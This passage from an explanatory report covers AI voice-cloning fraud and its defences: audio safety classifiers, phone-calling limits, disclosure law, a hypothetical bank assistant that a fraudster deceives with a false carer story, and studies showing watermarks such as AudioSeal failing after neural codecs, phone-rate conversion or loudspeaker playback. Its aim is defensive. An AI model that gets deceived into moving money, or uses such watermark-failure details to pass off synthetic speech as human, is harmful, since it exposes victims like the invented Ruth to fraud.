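Some of the published figures conflict. On the ElevenLabs recordings, AudioGuard's combined score is 89.0%, but SoundGuard alone scored 79.0%. If an answer counts as correct only when both parts are right, the combined score can't be higher than either part's, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different measurement. The results on Nemotron, one of the four existing sets, have the same problem.

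Developers can also plan for the effects of noise, threshold settings and language. Background noise and overlapping sound reduced accuracy on speech from 83.2% to 79.3%, a fairly small drop. Moving both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 lowered accuracy on AudioSafetyBench by four to six points, while extreme settings of 0.1 or 0.9 reduced it to about 40% or less. Language made a bigger difference. TextGuard, which was trained only on English examples, scored 0.86 in English, 0.69 in Spanish and 0.56 in Hindi on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

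Kang and colleagues tested complete clips, not live calls. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip, which would be slow for approving each reply before the listener hears it. GPT-4o responds in 320 milliseconds on average, so adding the check would bring the wait to about 1.7 seconds, plus the time needed to generate a clip long enough to check. AudioGuard seems better suited to screening recordings before a service clones the voices in them, or to running in the background while other controls protect the account.

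### Limits on phone calls

A provider that makes the calls itself can impose stricter limits than one that only supplies the model. A recent example is Grok Bot, an assistant that phones businesses for paying subscribers. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes how it navigates phone menus, waits on hold and negotiates bills, and how it uses temporary phone numbers and gives the user a live transcript. Long calls use up part of the subscriber's weekly allowance, which also makes mass calling less practical.

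Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* forbid mass calls, marketing, fraud and impersonation, and let customers call only people who have agreed to hear from them. They also make the customer legally responsible for every call. The provider can block numbers or whole regions, end calls, suspend access and take back the temporary numbers, which it owns. These powers probably do more to prevent fraud than the prohibitions, which a fraudster would ignore.

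Once OpenAI enables outbound calling for a GPT-Live developer, the developer decides whom the assistant calls and how often. An honest developer can set a daily limit, restrict calls to existing customers and keep the assistant from dialing a number that a caller has just supplied.

### Telling people they are talking to AI

OpenAI requires developers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. It follows a similar practice on its own phone line, where ChatGPT introduced itself as "an AI assistant" when the line opened to callers in the United States in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

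When the exact wording of an announcement matters, OpenAI recommends that the developer's application control the playback instead of leaving it to the model. GPT-Live may paraphrase an instruction, and the confirmation that it received the instruction doesn't prove that anyone heard the words. Grok Bot's calls include an announcement that they come from a virtual assistant, and customers may not change or disable it.

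US law deals mainly with consent. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on robocalls. Callers therefore need consent before using such a voice in most calls to cellphones. In August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to waive this requirement for political calls. The group argued that the waiver would help campaigns reach more voters, including in other languages (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Some laws against deceiving voters would still have applied.

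In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) objected for the National Consumer Law Center that the change could spread deepfakes of familiar voices. *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that when the comment period closed in October, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order.

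The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure more directly. Article 50 makes providers design systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Under the Act's original timetable, adopted in 2024, this duty applies from August 2, 2026. The duty to mark generated audio is separate.

Disclosure would ruin some scams and barely affect others. Nobody can pass as Daniel in tears after an announcement that a virtual assistant is calling. But the same announcement could make a fake bank seem more genuine, since real banks are starting to use AI too. And a fraudster who controls the announcement will leave it out when it would hurt the scam.

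### A bank's telephone assistant

Suppose Ruth's bank has an assistant with two tools a thief could exploit, one that changes the phone number on an account and one that sends payments. Real banks are moving in this direction. BBVA, for example, is exploring Presence for everyday banking by phone in Mexico.

A developer can add a permission check to the payment tool that blocks unauthorized payments even when a caller deceives the assistant. For example, a criminal could open an account at the bank, pass its identity check and then call the assistant, claiming to be Ruth's carer. He asks it to pay her electricity bill from her account but gives his own account details for the payment. His story might convince the model, and a transcript check might find nothing wrong. The payment tool's code would still reject the payment, because the money would come from an account that doesn't belong to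 the verified caller.

Checking whether the caller may pay from an account doesn't stop someone who has cloned Ruth's voice and knows her date of birth. The bank thinks the caller is Ruth, so a payment from her account looks permitted. AudioGuard would detect an unknown speaker, and if the bank identifies customers by voice, a good clone might pass. A confirmation outside the call is useful here. The payment tool pauses, and the bank's app has Ruth confirm or reject a $4,000 payment to a new recipient on the phone she registered months ago. Ruth didn't make the call, so she rejects the payment.

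The caller could try to change the phone number first, so that the confirmation goes to a different phone. That change needs Ruth's approval on the old phone, and the bank could also delay payments to new recipients for a day or two after the number changes. Customers who have lost their phones will find this annoying and will need help from staff. Unless staff follow equally strict rules, the fraudster will ask to speak to one of them and tell the same story.

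The confirmation fails if Ruth makes the call herself while Sergeant Mills tells her what to say, because the voice, the phone and the approval are all genuine. The bank can still notice that a retired teacher is sending an unusually large sum to a stranger, pause the payment and pass the call to an employee who asks what the money is for. A rule about amounts and recipients is probably more dependable than relying on the assistant to detect fear in her voice, since the models Wang and colleagues tested often ignored a speaker's tone.

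A fraudster can also avoid the bank's systems by building an imitation of its assistant and having it call Ruth. None of the bank's guardrails run on that call. If the imitation uses a commercial model, the provider's classifiers or account monitoring might end the call. Otherwise, Ruth's best protection is to hang up and call the number printed on her bank card.

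## Can synthetic speech be recognized once it reaches the victim?

If a fraudster's call reaches Ruth, software could still check the voice she hears for two kinds of evidence. The provider may have hidden a watermark in the audio, which a matching detector can find, or the speech generator may have left accidental traces. Such software could be a real help because people recognize only about six in ten clones by ear. But either finding would show only that a machine produced the speech, not that the call is fraudulent, since honest businesses use voice assistants too.

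### How an audio watermark works

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe AudioSeal, a speech watermark from Meta and its research partners. It consists of two neural networks trained together. The generator takes speech *s* and produces a very quiet signal *δ* of the same length. The watermarked speech is their sum:

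s_w = s + δ

The detector scores each audio sample (there are 16,000 per second) from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain the watermark. To judge a whole clip, the software averages these scores and reports a watermark if the average is above 0.5. A ten-second recording with two seconds of marked speech would average about 0.2, so the software would not report a watermark, although the individual scores would still show where the marked part is. This could easily happen with a recorded phone call in which the victim does most of the talking.

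Training penalizes the generator for an audible watermark and the detector for mistakes. People have trouble hearing a quiet sound at the same time and frequency as a louder one, so the generator learns to hide the watermark under the speech. During training, San Roman and colleagues also added noise and echo to the marked audio, filtered it, and compressed it so that the watermark would survive similar damage. They tested AudioSeal on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips.

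| Change to the audio | Marked clips detected | Unmarked clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% | 0% |
| Only a middle band of frequencies kept | 100% | 0% |
| White noise added | 86% | 4% |
| Low frequencies removed | 82% | 60% |
| Average of all 15 conditions | 98% | 4% |

The 82% in the fifth row is nearly meaningless, because the detector also flagged most of the unmarked clips. The other figures are somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the best threshold for each kind of damage. A detector in everyday use must work with one threshold, and the damage to the audio is usually unknown.

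AudioSeal's results also depend on the type of compression. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) again reports perfect detection after MP3 and AAC. With neural codecs, which compress speech into a compact code and then regenerate it, the detection rate fell to between 55% and 91% for one codec, depending on the setting, and to zero for another. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested speech from the full-duplex model Moshi. AudioSeal detected 82.3% of watermarked answers after eight passes through a neural codec, but it also flagged 75.3% of unwatermarked ones. Ordinary phone calls use conventional compression, so these results don't show how well AudioSeal would work on them.

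### Phone lines and loudspeakers

A traditional phone line carries 8,000 audio samples a second, which removes every frequency above 4,000 hertz. AudioSeal uses twice that rate. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested whether the message in AudioSeal's watermark could be recovered after audio was converted to the phone rate and back. The base model recovered 99.9% of the message's bits, but the streaming model, the more natural choice for live speech, recovered only 50.5%, about the same as guessing. A developer could therefore choose a watermark whose message is readable in the app but not after the audio passes through a phone call.

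Ruth might also put the call on speaker and record it with her laptop. *SoK* (2025) tested a similar setup by playing watermarked clips through a laptop's speaker and recording them with its microphone from half a metre, 2.5 metres and five metres away. Of nine watermarks, only WavMark and Timbre still worked well at half a metre. AudioSeal's message was close to random even there, and most watermarks did badly at the longer distances. Five clips per watermark are too few to rank similar systems, but a drop from nearly perfect to random is unlikely to be due to chance.

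### Which assistants mark their speech

The main voice assistants use a different watermark, Google's SynthID. SynthID converts the sound into a spectrogram (a picture of how its frequencies change over time), adds the watermark to the picture, and converts the result back into sound. Google DeepMind says the watermark is robust to added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, but its description includes no detection or false-alarm rates.

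All speech from Google's Gemini audio models carries SynthID, according to Google DeepMind. OpenAI added it on July 31, 2026, to "supported audio" from GPT-Live in ChatGPT Voice and the API, but warns that coverage can vary with the product, the model and the way a user exports the audio.

The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs is adopting SynthID too. According to Fletcher in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, the company started with text-to-speech for free users and planned to extend the watermark to all its audio within weeks. He reports a high detection rate and few false positives in the company's own tests, but again gives no figures. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow. It doesn't mention SpaceXSI, so it is unclear whether Grok Voice marks its speech.

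Anyone can now upload a file to Google's SynthID Detector or OpenAI's verification page, so independent testing is possible. A researcher could play watermarked speech over real phone lines, upload the recordings and count how many the detectors recognize. For now, there is much more public evidence about AudioSeal than about the watermark that ChatGPT and Gemini use.

Ruth would need a recording to check anything, and most phone calls don't leave one. OpenAI's *Content provenance* limits audio files to 60 seconds and cautions that a negative result doesn't rule out AI. The speech could come from another company's model, or compression could have weakened the watermark. A positive result means the file contains a recognized watermark, but it doesn't identify the customer.

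Such a result could still help investigators, who rarely know which product a fraudster used. If a recording of Sergeant Mills contained OpenAI's watermark, the police would know which company to ask for account records. A watermark can also carry an identifier. San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal with 10,000 possible identifiers and various kinds of damage to the audio. AudioSeal picked the right identifier for 56.4% of clips, and a wrong one for 11.8% of the clips in which it detected a watermark. Identifiers recovered this way are useful for generating leads but far too unreliable for accusing a customer.

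If phones could detect SynthID during a call, a warning would expose "Daniel" immediately, because Ruth's grandson wouldn't use an AI voice to ask her for help. The warning would be less useful against a fake bank, because her real bank's calls would contain the same watermark if it also used GPT-Live.

### Signed records for files

Provenance metadata is a record of where a file came from, attached to the file itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes OpenAI. When someone makes a picture in ChatGPT, OpenAI's software records details such as the tool and the time of creation, then adds a cryptographic signature tied to the file's contents. Anyone can verify the signature with software, and it no longer matches if somebody changes the picture or the record.

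The signature makes a record hard to forge, but OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploading a file, converting it or taking a screenshot can remove this metadata. OpenAI therefore also gives its images a SynthID watermark, which is part of the picture itself. Ruth could upload the court receipt to OpenAI's verification page, which might find the watermark even if her messaging app had removed the record. The check would not reveal a forgery made with ordinary editing software.

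An ordinary phone call has no standard place for a C2PA record, because the network sends Ruth's phone a stream of compressed sound rather than a file. Even if there were a place for one, a signature tied to the original audio would no longer match if the network converted the sound to another format on the way. OpenAI's verification service checks C2PA records only for images and relies on SynthID alone for audio.

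### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the timetable, entered into force on July 27, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the new dates. The duty applied from August 2 to systems that reached the market on or after that day, and providers of older systems had until December 2 to comply.

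Because OpenAI launched GPT-Live in ChatGPT on July 8, it would have had until December to start marking the speech, but it began in July. Grok Voice 3.0 came out in October, so if SpaceXSI offers it in the EU as a new system, the marking duty applied from the first day. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

A code of practice explains how companies can comply. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* dates it to June 10, 2026, and describes two sections. One covers how providers mark AI-generated content and make it detectable, and the other covers how the people and companies that use AI systems label deepfakes and some AI-generated text. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed that it is an adequate guide to the legal duties. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of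 AI-generated content* notes that the code separates measures that signatories "will" take from those it encourages or permits.

The law requires the provider to mark synthetic speech, which is sensible because a fraudster wouldn't label his own deepfake. But a machine-readable watermark warns Ruth only if something on her side reads it. The law also can't ensure that speech carries a watermark if it comes from a tool that a criminal has downloaded and modified.

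### Detecting speech without a watermark

For unmarked speech, developers train a detector on many recordings labelled as real or synthetic. The detector gives each recording a score, and training adjusts the detector until synthetic recordings score differently from real ones. Some detectors analyze a spectrogram, while others work on the raw sound wave. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes detectors that look specifically for traces of a vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave in many speech generators.

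A detector of synthetic speech can rely on the wrong features. San Roman and colleagues tested a classifier that perfectly separated untouched recordings from speech generated by Meta's Voicebox model. When the real recordings had also passed through a vocoder, the classifier wrongly flagged 11% to 19% of them and missed 6% to 32% of the generated clips. It had apparently learned to recognize the vocoder more than the artificial speech.

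Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with the equal error rate (EER). A strict threshold catches more fakes but flags more real speech, and a lenient one does the opposite. As *A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) explains, the EER is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common:

share of fakes accepted = share of real recordings rejected = EER

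With an equal error rate (EER) of 5%, a detector tested on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real recordings would miss 50 fakes and reject 50 real recordings. The EER is convenient for comparing detectors, but researchers set the threshold after seeing which recordings are fake, while a phone company has to choose one beforehand. The company would probably also want a much lower error rate on real calls than on fakes, because nearly all its calls are genuine.

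### From the contest to the telephone

ASVspoof 5, a 2024 contest, is the standard test. According to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), the contest's training data contained eight kinds of synthetic speech, its development data another eight and its final evaluation data sixteen. The organizers' paper, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), describes attacks designed to fool detection software and reports that leading earlier detectors did rather poorly. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper by a company that sells detection software, lists an equal error rate of 29.12% for one of these earlier detectors and 2.59% for the best of the entries allowed to use outside training data.

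Even good detectors lose accuracy when the generators change. In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), one detector had an equal error rate of 0.34% on the contest's development data and 4.75% on the evaluation data. Another version had a higher error rate in development (1.82%) but a lower one in evaluation (4.17%), so choosing the version with the lower error on familiar data would have meant choosing the one that did worse in the evaluation.

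*Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) shows that unfamiliar recordings of real people can be as difficult for detectors as speech from unfamiliar generators. The study compared a very small detector, suitable for devices with little memory, with several larger neural ones. On familiar sources, the small detector had an equal error rate of 0.021%, matching the best of the larger ones. The study then tested all the detectors on new sources without retraining them.

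| New source | Small detector | Larger neural detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings correctly accepted | 98.4% | 71.8–90.7% |
| Synthetic speech correctly detected | 82.5–99.5% | 94–100% |

The larger detectors caught more of the new synthetic speech, but they also labeled 9% to 28% of the new human recordings as fake. On a phone, they would wrongly warn Ruth about a large share of her real friends. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026), a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, considers both problems fundamental: a detector may receive speech from a kind of generator new to it, and every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

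Commercial detectors now report much lower error rates on ASVspoof 5. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites a public leaderboard with equal error rates of 0.38% for Modulate, 0.45% for Resemble AI and 0.79% for Hiya, though the leaderboard doesn't document which part of the evaluation data it uses. Neural Defend's own detector caught 99.94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.16% of the real recordings. These results are excellent, but the test is two years old, so developers have had time to adapt to it, and it predates GPT-Live and Grok Voice 3.0.

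Sources disagree about whether detectors work on phone calls. Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ultrasound Watermark* that phone compression and echo often hide or distort the traces that detectors need. Neural Defend argues that its detector is as reliable on WhatsApp and mobile calls as on clean files, with about one error in 1,300 recordings. That figure comes from the contest's transmission conditions, not from real scam calls, and it combines errors on fake and real recordings. The false-alarm rate from the whole test, 0.16% or one in 625, is more relevant to genuine callers. The company's results suggest that compression alone need not defeat a detector. An independent test on real calls, with new speech generators and noisy rooms, would give much stronger evidence of whether detectors work on the phone.

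### Proving that a call is genuine

Some researchers have tried to authenticate real callers instead of detecting synthetic speech. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system for people who have already exchanged a secret key. The caller's phone hides a short signal in the speech to indicate that it can prove its identity. The other phone replies with a random number, also hidden in speech. The caller's phone uses that number and the secret key to calculate an answer, and the other phone does the same calculation to check it. An impostor who has the caller's voice but not the key can't produce the right answer, and reusing an old answer won't work because the number changes with every call.

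CallShield is designed for phone audio sampled 8,000 times a second and hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second. With error correction, the random number and the answer take 511 bits each. Two short signals of 31 bits each bring the total to 1,084 bits, or about 43 seconds of speech, before any retries. By then, the "Daniel" in the invented call would already have passed the phone to Sergeant Mills. Ruth's phone could alert her sooner that the opening signal was missing, but the signal would also be missing whenever the real Daniel borrowed a friend's phone. The researchers tested CallShield on recorded telephone conversations with simulated delays and distortion, not on a live network.

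Hao and colleagues instead check that a person is speaking into the caller's phone. The phone emits ultrasound, records the reflections from the moving mouth and jaw, and uses them to create a watermark in the speech. An app on the other phone checks that the movements match the words. The prototype adds less than 200 milliseconds of delay, and they tested it with 22 speakers and eight smartphone models. Replayed or synthetic speech should fail the check. A criminal who played Sergeant Mills in his own voice would presumably pass, because his mouth movements would match his words.

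The two systems work only if both the caller and the recipient use them. That is realistic within a family or company, but not for a first call from a real police officer.

### Warnings during a call

A phone can also check the conversation for signs of a scam. Google's Scam Detection, introduced for Pixel phones in late 2024, uses an AI model on the phone to look for conversation patterns typical of fraud and warns the user during the call, so the audio doesn't have to go to Google. A cloud service could use a larger model, but customers would have to send their private calls to a company.

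This approach suits the Sergeant Mills case well, because a demand for secrecy and an urgent payment would be suspicious whether his voice was cloned, preset or human. But a real bank's fraud department also calls about urgent problems with money, and scams are rare enough that even an accurate system could produce mostly false alarms.

People also have to understand a warning and act on it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites research in which users misunderstood on-device tools for detecting phone scams, and design studies with older adults on the importance of trust and clear explanations and the danger that people start to ignore frequent warnings. These studies concern how people see the tools, so they don't measure how much money a warning saves. A good trial would switch the warnings on for a random selection of phones, then compare losses between phones with and without them and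 record how often users ignored a correct warning or hung up on a genuine caller.

In the ViKing experiment, far fewer participants disclosed secrets when they had been given a strong warning, which is some indirect evidence that warnings can work. But they received that warning before the call, when they weren't frightened or in a hurry.

### Calling back and safe words

Ruth can hang up and call Daniel on the number she already has, just as she can call her bank on the number printed on her card. Criminals can make a false number appear on her screen, as Sharon Brightwell's case shows, but a call she dials herself goes to Daniel's real phone unless someone has taken control of his number. This lets her check the caller's story without having to judge whether the voice is synthetic or rely on a detector.

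The support for calling back comes from how phone calls work and from individual frauds, not from a controlled trial. Deborah Del Mastro learned that the kidnapping was fake by calling back, but only after she had paid. Calling back is much harder when the scammer keeps the victim talking, though a relative or neighbor with another phone could make the call instead.

A family safe word works like CallShield's secret key but needs no software. Ruth and Daniel agree on a word in advance, and she asks for it whenever he calls in trouble. A scammer can clone Daniel's voice without learning a word he has never said in public. Unlike the key, the word is exposed to anyone who hears it, so the family should choose a new one after using it on a suspicious call.

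Safe words are also untested advice. Without deceiving anyone, researchers could measure how many people remember the word months later. To learn how many would insist on it while a grandchild seemed to be crying, they could borrow ViKing's design and have volunteers protect invented secrets with an agreed word. A safe word would not help Ruth identify Sergeant Mills, whom she has never met, but she could refuse to discuss bail until Daniel had given it.
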